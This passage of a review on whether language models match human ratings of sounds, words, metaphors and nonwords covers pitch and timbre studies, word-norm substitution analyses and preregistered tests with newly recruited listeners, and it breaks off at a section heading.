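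GPT-4 might also have recognised the frequencies from tables of musical notes, so Marjieh and colleagues shifted each one randomly by up to a tenth of a semitone. The correlation between its ratings and the listeners' rose from 0.92 to 0.95, possibly because exact frequencies had made the models exaggerate the octave effect. GPT-4 therefore wasn't simply looking up exact values. But the shifts changed each frequency by at most about 0.6%, so the nearest note and the 2:1 ratio of an octave were still easy to spot.

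### How close GPT-4 came to the panel

Marjieh and colleagues write that GPT-4 was "on par with human performance" for pitch and consonants, the two qualities for which they had recruited their own listeners. The claim depends on which measure of human agreement a reader uses. A preprint with the same title, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), gave a split-half reliability of 0.46 for consonants and 0.90 for pitch, while the published paper gives 0.63 and 0.95.

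The difference comes from a correction for panel size. The preprint's figures are correlations between random halves of the listeners, so they give the reliability of half a panel. The Spearman-Brown formula adjusts them to a full panel, raising 0.46 to 0.63 for consonants and 0.90 to 0.95 for pitch. Because GPT-4 had to predict the averages of full panels, its ceilings should be calculated from the corrected figures, which give about 0.79 for consonants and 0.97 for pitch. Using 0.46 instead would lower the consonant ceiling to 0.68 and make GPT-4 appear to reach 84% of it rather than 72%.

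The correct benchmark for "on par" is how well a second panel of the same size would correlate with the first, which is 0.63 for consonants (confidence interval 0.53 to 0.73). GPT-4's correlation of 0.57 is a little lower but within that interval, so the claim roughly holds if "human performance" means the average of a panel like this one.

That average was itself noisy. The 64 listeners gave about 55 ratings each, or 25 to 30 per pair of consonants, and a reliability of 0.63 from that many ratings implies that any two ratings of the same pair correlated at only about 0.06. One listener's rating would correlate at about 0.24 with the true values. GPT-4's average answer would correlate at 0.57/0.79, or 0.72, about as well as the average of 17 listeners' ratings per pair. That still leaves about half of the variance in the true values unexplained.

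For pitch, the correlation of 0.92 is just under the 0.95 that a second panel would reach, and GPT-4 matched that 0.95 with the shifted frequencies. No reliability estimate is available for the other four qualities. This matters most for taste and timbre, because a correlation of 0.42 could mean either that the model predicts poorly or that the human data are noisy.

### Instrument notes on twenty scales

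Siedenburg and Saitis (2023), in *The language of sounds unheard*, asked ChatGPT to rate instrument sounds on named scales and compared its ratings with those of the 540 listeners in the study by Reymore and colleagues. In each chat, they gave ChatGPT the name of one instrument and the registers of three notes (low, middle and high), and it rated all three notes on all 20 scales in one reply. They ran 50 separate chats for each of the eight instruments in February 2023, treated each chat as one rater, and discarded four chats with many missing answers.

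ChatGPT's average ratings correlated with the listeners' at 0.86 on "deep, thick, heavy" and at 0.81 on "sparkling, brilliant, bright". On the second scale it put the notes in roughly the right order but clearly rated them too high overall. *Language captures rich information about perceptibility* reports a similar error. People and two GPT models judged whether someone could see or hear an object from various distances. The models' judgements correlated highly with those of sighted people and of people blind from birth, but both models underestimated what people can perceive.

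Siedenburg and Saitis found reliable positive correlations on 12 of the 20 scales. They calculated their confidence intervals by resampling the chats, so "reliable" means that more chats about the same 24 notes would give the same result. With so few notes, a correlation below about 0.40 could easily be due to the choice of notes, and some of the 12 might not hold for other instruments.

The other eight scales were smooth, projecting, percussive, pure, muted, sustained, open and focused. Noise in the human averages can't explain most of these failures. Two listeners' ratings correlated at only about 0.20 on a typical scale, but averaging 540 people raises the reliability above 0.99. Even if two listeners' ratings correlated at only 0.01, a model could reach a correlation of about 0.92 with the averages.

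Some of the mismatches may have arisen because ChatGPT wasn't told how the recordings were made. Reymore and colleagues had the vibraphone played with a bow so that all the notes would be sustained, whereas players normally strike it. The prompt gave only the word "vibraphone", so ChatGPT probably rated a struck one, which would make its ratings for "percussive" and "sustained" less accurate. The researchers also adjusted all the notes to equal loudness. Writers describe trumpets as powerful partly because they are loud, so that adjustment may have removed much of what "projecting, commanding, powerful" usually refers to. Both explanations are guesses, but a rating of the typical sound can be inaccurate when an experiment uses an unusual one.

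The brassy scale shows the same reliance on names. Different chats agreed with each other at 0.72 on how brassy each note was, while the listeners hardly agreed at all. Trumpets and trombones are brass instruments however a particular recording sounds, and ChatGPT seems to have based its ratings on that category.

Siedenburg and Saitis also ran a factor analysis, which groups scales that vary together into a few underlying dimensions. Three dimensions were enough for both the human and the ChatGPT ratings, but the two sets of dimensions did not match, with an overall correlation of −0.07. ChatGPT's ratings might therefore be good enough to rank notes by depth, but a researcher who used them to find the main dimensions of timbre would get the wrong ones.

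Across the 20 scales, the median correlation was 0.26 between two chats and 0.20 between two listeners. Despite the similar figures, the variation has different sources, so chats can't be treated as a sample of people. Listeners differ in their hearing, headphones and experience, whereas chats differ because the program picks its words partly at random, and the public version of ChatGPT used a setting that allowed a lot of randomness. Averaging more chats removes only that randomness. At a correlation of 0.26, the average of 46 chats already has a reliability of 0.94, so another 500 would hardly have helped.

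### Models that receive the recording

So far the evidence is mixed on whether models that receive the sound rate timbre better than text-only models, and the comparisons are loose. Deng, Pardo and Pappas (2026), in *Do Joint Language-Audio Embeddings Encode Perceptual Timbre Semantics?*, tested four models that convert recordings and text into lists of numbers, with similar lists for sounds and texts that match. These models don't answer questions, so the researchers rated each recording on a word such as "bright" or "raspy" by how close its numbers were to the word's.

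For the human data, 34 musically trained listeners had rated 61 Chinese and Western instruments on 16 words. The best model, LAION-CLAP, had a mean correlation of 0.117 with the listeners across the 16 words, and the other three were within 0.03 of zero. This is far below ChatGPT's 0.86 on depth, but that was ChatGPT's best scale rather than an average, and the two studies used different instruments, words and listeners.

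Deng and colleagues also added echo or changed the tone of three recordings, using settings that other people had chosen for words like "haunting" and "warm". As the effect grew stronger, LAION-CLAP placed the recording closer to the matching word in 73% of cases (83% for echo and 62% for changes of tone). So the models do respond to timbre, but they don't rank different instruments in the same order as listeners. Deng and colleagues suggest that descriptions of timbre are rare in the text the models learned from. A caption is more likely to contain "saxophone solo" than "a warm, slightly raspy saxophone".

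Some of the missing information is probably inside these networks. *Assessing the Alignment of Audio Representations with Timbre Similarity Ratings* (Tian, Lattner and Saitis, 2025) tested measures of similarity between sounds, without using words, against 2,614 human ratings of sound pairs from 21 older datasets. The measure that matched people best came from the inner layers of a CLAP-type network, and it did much better than the network's ordinary output. A simple hand-built summary of the sound spectrum also beat many trained networks. Another option is to train a network directly on listeners' ratings, as *Predicting Timbre Traits for Interpretable Assessment of Musical Sound Synthesizers* (2026) does for 20 timbre traits from Reymore's work. Such a predictor could in principle tell a bowed vibraphone from a struck one, but it needs human ratings to learn from.

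For pitch, receiving the sound can even be a disadvantage. *PitchBench* (Liessens Dujardin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) played single notes to five audio models and asked the models to name them. Qwen-3.5 Omni Plus named 92% correctly, Gemini 3.1 Pro 15% and Gemini 3 Flash 6%. A conventional pitch-tracking program scored 96%. The text-only models in the six-domain study didn't have to identify the pitch, because the prompt gave them the frequency. A researcher with recordings of simple tones could therefore measure the frequencies with a pitch tracker and send the numbers to a text-only model, which may well work better than sending the audio.

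### Why agreement varies so much

The models may do better on some qualities because those qualities have numerical labels. In the table, the three qualities with numerical labels score 0.84 or more and the other three 0.57 or less. For loudness, the numbers may explain nearly all of the score. The eight tones were half a decibel apart, and the human data recorded how often people mistook one for another. Subtracting one decibel value from the other would put most pairs in the right order, so 0.89 is weak evidence that the models do anything more than subtract. Colour is harder to explain this way, since names alone gave 0.79. Taking the ceiling into account also raises the score for consonants from 0.57 to 0.72, which narrows the gap with the numerical qualities.

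Smell is a useful case because it has no scale like hertz for pitch. Harada, Aleixandre and colleagues (2026), in *Odor Maps from the LLM-derived similarity scores*, asked GPT-4o-mini to rate the similarity of 160 smells from their names alone, such as "cis-3-hexenol" and "beta-ionone". The ratings correlated at 0.33 with distances between the smells in a 1985 dataset, for which over 100 people had rated each smell on 146 descriptions. The low correlation fits the numerical explanation, but it could also reflect how little people write about smells like beta-ionone.

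The second explanation is how much people write about a quality. ChatGPT did best on depth and brightness, which Siedenburg and Saitis describe as two of the most noticeable dimensions of musical sound, and worse on less established terms such as "projecting" and "muted". GPT-4's colour naming fits this explanation. When Marjieh and colleagues asked it to name colours from coordinates that are rarer on the web than hex codes, its answers matched people's less well, although its similarity ratings held up. How web pages describe a colour seems to matter, at least for some tasks.

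Cameron and Blackwell (2026), in *Structural and Representational Agency in LLM-Driven Timbre Generation and Interpolation*, tested the idea more directly. They gave two text-only models 52 words for sounds, from "bright" to "clangorous" and the Japanese "gorogoro", and asked them to predict seven qualities such as roughness and warmth. The words ranged from very well documented to almost absent from English writing, but Cameron and Blackwell found no consistent effect of documentation on accuracy. The test is weak because it used only 52 words and two models. The seven qualities were also all common ones, so the study leaves open whether models do worse on qualities that people rarely discuss.

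The choice of model did matter. The larger one, gemma4:31b, correlated at 0.73 with the reference values, averaged over the seven qualities, and the smaller one, gpt-oss:20b, at 0.36. The smaller model's error was larger than it would have been from always predicting the average sound. The reference values came from programs trained on listeners' ratings, not from listeners, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the 0.42 for timbre similarity. Harada and colleagues likewise found that agreement on smells rose with model size. In the six-domain study, GPT-4 scored about 0.15 higher than the average of the two older models on each of pitch, colour, consonants and taste, but no higher on timbre or loudness. The older figures for taste and consonants are therefore probably too low for current models, but it is less clear whether the same is true for timbre.

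In Cameron and Blackwell's study, a text-only rating also already replaces a measurement. Their sound-design program displays where a sound lies among the seven qualities, using a position from a model that has read the user's description but never received the sound. On three sets of sounds, the displayed positions were off by between 0.49 and 0.65, while always displaying the average sound would have been off by about 0.50. Part of the error comes from the way the program blends sounds. The program doesn't display any warning about the error.

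The third explanation is that the models had seen the human ratings in their training text, since four of the six datasets had been in print for years. If the models were mainly recalling published tables, they should have done best on those four. But taste and timbre, both published, gave the lowest correlations, and pitch, which was new, gave the highest. The smell ratings, available since 1985, gave only 0.33. Recall might have helped with colour and loudness, and Siedenburg and Saitis raise that possibility for loudness and timbre, but it can't explain the overall pattern.

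A model tested on new data may still have learned the finding from other texts. Nobody had published similarity ratings for these 25 tones, but psychologists had been writing about the similarity of octaves for decades. Likewise, ChatGPT could not have copied Reymore and colleagues' ratings, which appeared in early 2023, after its training data ended in 2021. But the earlier study of imagined instrument sounds, which used the same 20 scales, appeared in 2020, early enough to be in the training data. It could have helped ChatGPT judge which instruments sound woody, but not how the low notes differ from the high ones.

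Repeating either study with a current model would be a worse test than the original. Marjieh and colleagues' pitch and consonant ratings and Reymore's data are openly available, so a model trained in 2025 or 2026 may have learned from them. A high correlation on those items would no longer be evidence that the model can predict ratings it hasn't seen. Such evidence would require new listeners, or at least items that no one has rated before.

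## Machine-made ratings of words and their sounds

Psychologists have published human ratings of many thousands of words, known as word norms, so researchers can compare a model with people on far more items than the 24 notes or 12 instruments of the timbre studies. Word norms give each word's average rating on scales such as concreteness (how far the word refers to something people can see, touch or do) and valence (how pleasant it is). The Glasgow Norms cover nine scales and about 5,500 English words. The Lancaster Norms record how strongly people connect a word with each of six senses and with movements of five parts of the body.

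### What norms are for and what they cost

Experimenters use norms to choose words for their studies. Someone testing whether people read pleasant words faster than unpleasant ones has to make sure the pleasant words aren't also more concrete, because people read concrete words faster. Other researchers study the norms themselves, for example to find out whether children learn iconic words such as "slurp" earlier than other words.

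*Can large language models help augment English psycholinguistic datasets?* (Trott, 2024) estimates that collecting ten ratings for each of 40,000 words on one scale would cost at least $4,000 at the US minimum wage, or about $5,400 if a quarter of the ratings were unusable. Eleven scales would take 4.4 million judgements. Many words also need separate ratings for different contexts, because their meaning changes (a wooden table is more concrete than a data table).

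Trott paid about $320 for roughly 32,000 ratings from GPT-4. One human rating of each item would have cost nearly the same at the minimum wage. The saving came from using one machine rating per item where a panel would give ten or more, which only makes sense if that one rating is good enough to replace them.

### Agreement scale by scale

Whether machine ratings are good enough to replace human ones depends on the scale. In Trott's study, GPT-4's rank correlation with the human averages was 0.86 for the similarity of two words, 0.81 for concreteness, 0.59 for iconicity and 0.39 for dominance (how much a word makes a person feel in control).

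Hagihara and Miyazawa (2026), in *How well do large language models mirror human cognition of word concepts?*, found a similar spread with newer models. They asked two versions of GPT-4o and two of Meta's Llama 3.1 to rate 695 words that children learn early, on 21 scales. Each model received the whole list in one prompt, in shuffled order, ten times per scale. All four models correlated above 0.82 with people on concreteness, on imageability (how easily a word evokes a mental image) and on how easily a body can interact with the thing named. All four fell below 0.48 on iconicity and arousal (how exciting rather than calming a word is). Memory of the published tables can't explain the difference, since the arousal norms date from 2013 and the concreteness norms from 2014.

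Other studies report much better results for arousal. GPT-4 reached 0.66 in Trott's study, and *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025), which compared many models with the Glasgow Norms, lists arousal among the scales with better agreement and gender and dominance among those with worse agreement. For photographs, *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.81 between GPT-4o and people on arousal. Hagihara and Miyazawa used different human ratings, a different set of words and a prompt containing 695 words, any of which could have lowered their correlation. A correlation for arousal is therefore specific to the norms and prompt used.

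More broadly, models do worse on scales about the body. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares ratings from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini with the human ratings in the Glasgow and Lancaster Norms, for about 4,442 words. It groups 18 scales into seven that don't ask about any particular sense or movement (such as valence and concreteness), six about the senses, and five about movements of the legs, hands, mouth, torso and head.

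To allow for disagreement between people, they correlated each model's ratings with each person's and compared the results with the correlations between pairs of people. Four models and seven general scales gave 28 comparisons, and in 16 of them there was no evidence that the model agreed with people less well than people agreed with each other. The same was true in 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement, and all six of these involved GPT-4.

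Xu and colleagues also tested whether the models' ratings arranged words by similarity as people's ratings did, with "pasta" closer to "noodles" than to "roses". The GPT models did only slightly worse on the senses than on the general scales, but much worse on movement. The Google models did about as poorly on the senses as on movement. Xu and colleagues suggest that models do poorly on movement because people write less about how their bodies move than about what they see or feel, or because knowledge of movement depends more on having a body.

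Some of these results are harder to interpret because people disagree with each other. On dominance, both GPT models agreed with individual raters better than the raters agreed with each other. This is compatible with GPT-4's low 0.39 in Trott's study, because when people disagree this much, a typical rater also predicts the average poorly. As in the replacement tests, matching one rater doesn't make GPT-4 a good substitute for the panel.

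Xu and colleagues also asked whether training on images helps. GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained on text alone. The newer models improved most over the older ones on scales that people's ratings link to vision, such as imageability. The strength of that link accounted for 70% of the variation in improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and 26% from PaLM to Gemini. This fits the idea that images help, but the comparison covers only two pairs of models, and the newer model in each pair surely differed in other ways as well. GPT-4 also nearly caught up with people on taste, where GPT-3.5 had been far behind. Something other than images must have helped there, because people's taste ratings have almost no correlation with their visual ones (0.01).

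### Kinds of word and use of the scale

Machine ratings can correlate well with human ratings over a whole list of words but poorly within part of it. Hagihara and Miyazawa found that the models agreed with people least on function words such as "of" and "because", where the average correlation was 0.13 to 0.21 lower than for other kinds of word. People rated "in" and "more" as more concrete than "of" and "because", but the models rated them all as abstract. A researcher who used the models' ratings to match function words for concreteness would conclude that almost any two matched.

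Trott also found that GPT-4 consistently rated opposites such as "win" and "defeat" as far more similar than people did. The model overestimated how related two meanings of one word are, too, as with "cape" in "red cape" and "rocky cape".

Models also use the numbers on a scale differently. In an example from *Psycholinguistic Word Features*, people rated "bicycle" 6.81 and "bid" 3.42 for concreteness. A small model rated them 4.73 and 4.50, while GPT-4o rated them 7 and 2.96. Both models put the words in the right order, but a cut-off of 5 would include "bicycle" with GPT-4o's ratings and exclude it with the small model's. Hagihara and Miyazawa tried to correct the models by giving them between 10% and 50% of the human ratings as examples, but saw no clear improvement on the remaining words.

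Where plenty of human ratings exist, a program trained directly on them may well be a better choice than a language model's judgements. *A multimodal transformer-based tool for automatic generation of concreteness ratings across languages* reports that such a program's ratings correlated with people's at 0.93 for English words and 0.85 for English expressions of several words. For Estonian expressions the correlation was 0.68, or 0.80 after the researchers saw the results and removed some items.

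### Ratings that depend on spelling and sound

A model can rate "peach" for concreteness from what people have written about peaches, but nobody has written about "wrorgue", so the model has to rate such a nonword from its spelling.

Miyakawa, Matsuhira and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Agree with Humans on Emotional Associations to Nonsense Words?*, gave GPT-4 the same task that 120 English speakers had done in an earlier study. The rater picks the nonwords most and least associated with an emotion from each set of four. A nonword's score is the number of times raters chose it as "most" minus the number of times they chose it as "least", divided by the number of times it appeared. Across 272 nonwords and six emotions, GPT-4's scores correlated with the human ones at 0.40 on average, ranging from 0.26 for surprise to 0.47 for disgust.

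The paper sets this against a correlation of about 0.69 "among humans", but that figure is a split-half reliability, so two single people would agree much less. Adjusting it to the full panel gives a reliability of about 0.82 and a ceiling of 0.90, so GPT-4 correlated at roughly 0.44 with the true scores. By the formula from the section on replacement tests, that is worth only one or two human judgements per nonword, whereas the human scores rest on 24. (If the published figure already included the adjustment, GPT-4 would be worth about three.)

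GPT-4's explanations often mentioned real words with similar spellings. It linked "juy" with "joy", "roice" with "rejoice" and "voathe" with "loathe". People may do this too, but a model that relies on these similarities would have little basis for rating a nonword that resembles no real word.

Iconicity ratings of real words fall between the two cases, because the rater needs to know both a word's meaning and its sound. GPT-4's 0.59 is slightly higher than the correlation between two sets of human ratings, which Trott reports as only 0.48 to 0.55, depending on whether the people in the older study had heard or read the words. GPT-4 correlated with the older set at 0.53 and 0.58. The two panels may have understood the question differently, in which case a model's ratings can hardly match both.

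*With Ears to See and Eyes to Hear* (Loakman, Li and Lin, 2024) repeated the iconicity test with eight more models. The weakest had correlations near zero, and GPT-3.5 reached 0.42. A later version of GPT-4 scored 0.54 on 7,000 words, compared with 0.58 for the version Trott used, so an update under the same product name can make ratings worse.

Loakman and colleagues also tried two classic tests of sound symbolism, the tendency of people to connect certain sounds with certain shapes or sizes. Most people call a spiky shape "kiki" and a rounded one "bouba". The researchers generated 50 pictures of spiky or rounded things and asked models that accept images to choose between two nonwords for each. In only a few cases did the models agree with the majority of ten people more often than the 50% expected from guessing. The models did better on the tests of size, which used pairs such as "zil"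 and "zal", and GPT-4 agreed with people more than 90% of the time on some pairs. Telling the models what the experiment was about helped, particularly with size. The results are only suggestive, because there were so few nonword pairs and some models tended to choose whichever name came first.

Later work hasn't produced steady progress:

- *Iconicity in Large Language Models* (2025) had GPT-4 invent words whose sound suggests their meaning. The 672 Czech and German participants guessed those meanings better than the meanings of words from distant real languages, and simulated participants run on GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet guessed better than the people did. Someone choosing a brand name would therefore get too high an estimate of how many customers will understand it.
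- *Do Language Models Associate Sound with Meaning?* (2025) tested models that accept several kinds of input. The small Qwen2.5-Omni-7B matched human ratings best, and larger ones such as Gemini 2.5 Flash were further from people. That contradicts the idea that bigger models simply learn more sound symbolism.
- *Hearing Like Humans?* (2026) played recorded speech to eight models. The models with publicly available weights failed to connect the sounds with the shapes, which is the part of the task that makes "bouba" round for about 95% of people.
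- *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) compared models with individual Italian speakers on choices about nonwords. In its first experiment the models agreed with people 48.5% to 58.8% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. FastText, an older program that represents a word by the short strings of letters in it, agreed 66.3% of the time. Telling the models to answer as native Italian speakers made no difference.

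The fastText result is the most informative of these because it shows that a much simpler program could predict a pattern in the human choices from spelling. The language models' poor scores therefore can't be explained only by people answering at random. Results are better when researchers choose nonwords that contrast with each other, and *Evidence for systematic semantic structure in individual letters* (2026) used such pairs to test models' predictions on new participants.

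### Metaphors

Metaphors are a harder test than single words because the words are familiar but the combination may be rare. In *Can GPT replace human raters?*, Mangiaterra, Al-Azary and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of 687 Italian and English metaphors from three GPT models. Ratings from the largest, GPT-4o, correlated with human ratings at 0.79 for the comprehensibility of English metaphors, though only 48 had human ratings of comprehensibility. The correlations for familiarity were 0.61 in English and 0.65 in Italian, and those for imageability were 0.37 and 0.65. Familiarity ratings were closer to people's for metaphors about mental qualities ("parents are shields", 0.77) than for those about physical ones ("some singers are nightingales", 0.60), which fits Xu and colleagues' finding about the senses.

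Mangiaterra and colleagues also ran everything twice. The two sets of ratings correlated above 0.90 for every model and scale through the programming interface (API), where they could minimise randomness, but between 0.66 and 0.91 for GPT-4o-mini through the ChatGPT web page. The web version also agreed less with people on Italian familiarity, at 0.20 compared with 0.42 through the API. Researchers who paste their items into a chat window may get noticeably worse data from the same model.

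*LLMs replicate metaphor norms based on word co-occurrence* (Pissani, Jobanputra and Demberg, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on 300 two-word metaphors such as "sharp mind". The table gives the range across the models. Reliability here means consistency across three runs of the same model, and the ceiling comes from the reliability of the human averages.

| Scale | Ceiling | Reliability across runs | Correlation with people |
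|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 0.94 | 0.91–0.99 | 0.58–0.77 |
| Metaphoricity (figurative or literal) | 0.97 | 0.84–0.97 | 0.45–0.67 |
| Concreteness | 0.93 | 0.82–0.97 | 0.44–0.60 |
| Aptness (how well the image fits) | 0.88 | 0.78–0.96 | 0.24–0.46 |
| Constituency (which word is figurative) | 0.96 | 0.51–0.98 | 0.05–0.81 |

Model ratings matched people's best on familiarity and metaphoricity. Pissani and colleagues point out that a model can judge familiarity from how often words occur together, whereas aptness requires working out what a sharp thing and a mind have in common. Noisy human data can't explain the poor results for aptness, since the ceiling for aptness is 0.88. Reliability across runs also doesn't indicate accuracy. On constituency, Mistral Small gave nearly the same ratings every time, with a reliability of 0.87, but their correlation with people's ratings was only 0.07.

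The researchers also presented each metaphor either in a sentence or alone. Context seems to have helped the models match human ratings of familiarity, although the researchers concluded that it made no systematic difference. All eight models agreed better with people when the metaphor came in a sentence, by 0.06 to 0.19, even though the human ratings were equally reliable in both conditions. There was no such pattern for aptness, with three models agreeing better in context and five worse.

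### Putting machine ratings into an analysis

Most researchers use norms to study something else, so they need to know whether machine ratings would change their results. Trott's substitution analysis tests this by rerunning an analysis with machine ratings in place of the human ones and comparing the two sets of results.

In one test, Trott repeated a published regression that predicts a word's iconicity from eight properties, including its frequency, its concreteness and the age at which people learn it. With GPT-4's iconicity ratings in place of the human ones, every coefficient kept its sign, but those for word frequency, age of acquisition and sensory experience changed significantly in size. In a second test, on how related two uses of a word are, all five coefficients kept their signs, but four were significantly smaller with GPT-4's ratings. In both tests, GPT-4's ratings could have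 replaced the human ones for finding the direction of an effect, but not for estimating its size.

A third test did produce a reversal. Trott correlated the nine Glasgow scales with one another, first using human ratings and then GPT-4's. People rated pleasant words as somewhat more exciting (a correlation of 0.31 between valence and arousal), while GPT-4 rated them as slightly less exciting (−0.16). Yet GPT-4 agreed fairly well with people on each scale separately (0.76 for valence and 0.66 for arousal).

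Hagihara and Miyazawa ran a parallel test on the age at which children learn words, as reported by parents. Human ratings of arousal had almost no correlation with that age (−0.03). The correlation was −0.25 with GPT-4o's ratings, so children seemed to learn exciting words earlier, but 0.25 with GPT-4o-mini's, so they seemed to learn them later. Two models from the same company would have led to opposite conclusions, and the human ratings support neither.

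Hagihara and Miyazawa's other results were less dramatic. Concreteness correlated with age at −0.29 using human ratings and −0.24 using GPT-4o's. For babiness, meaning how strongly a word makes people think of babies, the correlation was −0.29 using human ratings and −0.52 using GPT-4o's. They suggest that the human ratings may be noisier, which would weaken their correlations. Noise could explain the whole gap only if the human babiness averages had a reliability of about 0.31 or lower, which would be very poor for a published norm. Another possible explanation is that GPT-4o's babiness ratings draw on training text about which words toddlers say first. If so, the ratings would partly contain the ages they are supposed to predict.

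The general problem is that a correlation between two sets of ratings says little about how either relates to a third thing. Suppose human ratings of some words correlate at a = 0.30 with reading speed, and a model's ratings correlate at b = 0.90 with the human ones. The correlation between the model's ratings and reading speed can then be anything between

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)),

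which here is −0.15 to 0.69. The sign is guaranteed only if a² + b² is greater than 1, so b would have to be above 0.95. In practice the extremes are unlikely. If the model's errors have nothing to do with reading speed, the correlation shrinks to ab, or 0.27, and the conclusion survives. GPT-4o's figure for concreteness is close to what this predicts. The trouble comes when the errors are themselves related to the outcome, as they may be for babiness.

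Better agreement with human ratings also doesn't rule out exaggeration. GPT-4o and the two Llama models agreed with people about equally well on average, but GPT-4o exaggerated the links between ratings and age across the 21 scales, while the Llama models showed no significant exaggeration.

The metaphor studies tested whether machine ratings could replace human ratings in predicting people's reactions. Mangiaterra and colleagues found that people respond faster to familiar metaphors, by nearly the same amount whether the familiarity ratings come from people (a coefficient of −0.046) or from GPT-4o (−0.038). Ratings from the ChatGPT web page showed no effect. They also tested the N400, a dip in the brain's electrical signal about 400 milliseconds after a word, which tends to be larger when the word is harder to process. GPT-4o's familiarity ratings predicted the N400 at the middle and back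 of the head, though with a smaller coefficient than people's ratings (0.57 against 0.95). They did not predict it at the front, where people's ratings did. Machine ratings of imageability did not predict the N400 anywhere, although human ratings did. GPT-4o's correlation with people on Italian metaphors was 0.65 for both scales, so it could not have shown which scale would fail.

Pissani and colleagues also had mixed results. Ratings from all eight models reproduced the links of familiarity with word frequency and with aptness, and ratings from seven reproduced the negative link between metaphoricity and concreteness. Model ratings did much worse as substitutes in an experiment with only 24 metaphors, where people took longer to reject a misleading literal word when the metaphor was more concrete. No model's ratings reproduced that effect, and Qwen3-32B's showed a reliable effect in the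 opposite direction. Apertus-70B's ratings reproduced an effect of aptness on accuracy, but they correlated at only 0.07 with the human aptness ratings for those 24 metaphors, so the match may well be due to chance.

The last test used 24 metaphors built around verbs. Llama-3.3-70B's familiarity ratings had the highest correlation with human ratings, 0.81, but didn't reproduce the finding that people understand familiar metaphors better. Qwen3-Next's ratings, with a correlation of 0.42, showed a trend in that direction. Twenty-four items are too few to say which model is better, but a researcher who picked the model with the highest correlation would have missed the effect.

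*Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), a practical guide, recommends substitution analyses alongside correlations and advises against publishing machine-made norms without checking the method against human data. Where no human ratings exist, it suggests collecting them for several thousand words. The model can't have seen these new ratings in training.

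## Model predictions tested on newly recruited listeners

A researcher can make sure that a model has not already read the human ratings by reversing the usual order and collecting the model's ratings first. The researcher files these predictions in a dated public registry (a preregistration) before people rate the items.

### What the order of work rules out

The registration has to specify the method as well as the predictions. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) lists the prompts, the sampling settings, the rules for reading and discarding replies, the formula for the measured variable, and the rule for choosing the model. Otherwise a researcher can try ten prompts and register the one that happened to give the best result. The paper also suggests registering all this before the model used for the confirmatory test is released, because a prompt tuned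 to one model often fails on the next. Newly recruited listeners can provide the same safeguard, since nobody could have tuned the prompt to their ratings.

Recruiting new listeners is not a sufficient test if the items are famous, because the model may already know them. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) reports twelve preregistered experiments on ChatGPT and an open model, Vicuna. In one, both models gave more "round" answers to nonwords such as "maluma" than to ones such as "takete", but psychologists had been writing about those two for decades. The problem also arises with recorded speech. In *Hearing Like Humans?*, Gemini 3.5 Flash matched "bouba" to the round shape and "kiki" to the pointed one every time, while people did so 81% and 62% of the time respectively. Its ratings of 536 less famous spoken nonwords correlated with listeners' ratings at only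 0.39, against a ceiling of about 0.92. The model had probably recognised the two famous words.

In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) built 1,271 simulated residents of the Baltimore area, each from one real person's profile and 258 survey answers given in 2025. GPT-4.1 then answered 22 new questions as each simulated resident. The researchers registered these predictions on 8 July 2026, before 1,161 real residents answered the same questions.

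The simulation put the questions in roughly the right order by average answer, with a rank correlation of 0.71, though the uncertainty is wide (0.34 to 0.90) because there were only 22 questions. Two statistical predictions based only on the 2025 answers reached 0.22 and 0.19. Some of the simulation's predicted averages were far off. It predicted that 64% of people had opened a window in the past day, but only 37.5% had. The simulated residents also agreed with each other too much, and the simulation's ranking of the questions by how much the answers varied missed the registered threshold.

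GPT-4.1 also predicted which questions would divide city from county residents (0.88) but not which would divide conservatives from liberals (0.08). Bafna and colleagues compared these figures with the correlation between two random halves of the human sample, which was 0.35 for politics and 0.55 for employment. The model had room to improve on both, even though its 0.57 for employment slightly exceeds the split-half figure. The split-half figures are reliabilities of half a sample, and converting them in the usual way gives ceilings of about 0.72 for politics and 0.84 for employment.

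### A prediction for every pair of letters

The most thorough test of this kind on the sound of words is the 2026 study of single letters mentioned in the previous section. It tested whether a letter carries a feeling, so that a word with an x seems spikier than the same word with an m. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote pairs of nonwords that differ in one letter, such as "laxbix" and "lambim". After screening, 4,420 pairs remained, made up of 8,714 different nonwords. They covered all 210 pairs of consonants and all 10 pairs of vowels, giving 220 letter contrasts with about 20 nonword pairs each.

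Three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite) then rated every nonword five times on nine scales from 0 to 100, producing more than a million text-only ratings. The scales were size, shape (round to spiky), brightness, texture, speed, temperature, pleasantness, weight and elevation (how high up the word seems to be).

For each contrast and scale, the author computed an effect size, Cohen's d, which is the average difference in rating between the two nonwords of a pair, divided by the standard deviation of those differences over all the pairs with that contrast. If words with o are rated 12 points bigger than words with i on average, and the standard deviation is 10, then d is 1.2. A difference of only 3 points with a standard deviation of 2 gives 1.5, so a small difference that is consistent across pairs can produce a higher d than a large one that varies more.

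Four preregistered tests followed, with 1,388 participants in total. On each trial, participants compared two nonwords by answering a question such as "Which feels spikier?", so guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Test | People | Pairs of nonwords | How the items were chosen | Who predicted the answer | Chose the predicted word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print, selected | 93 | 54 | Large effects in all three models | The models | 85.3% |
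| Print, all contrasts | 688 | 440 | Two random pairs for each contrast | The models | 65.7% |
| Speech, selected | 155 | 30 | High agreement among the models | The models | 76.7% |
| Speech, random contrasts | 452 | 40 | Random draw from the other 190 contrasts | Earlier readers or the author | 68.4% |

The readers were native English speakers. The listeners were native speakers of English, Spanish, Japanese, Mandarin or Arabic. They heard a synthetic voice, got the question in their own language and never saw the spelling.

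### Selected items and random ones

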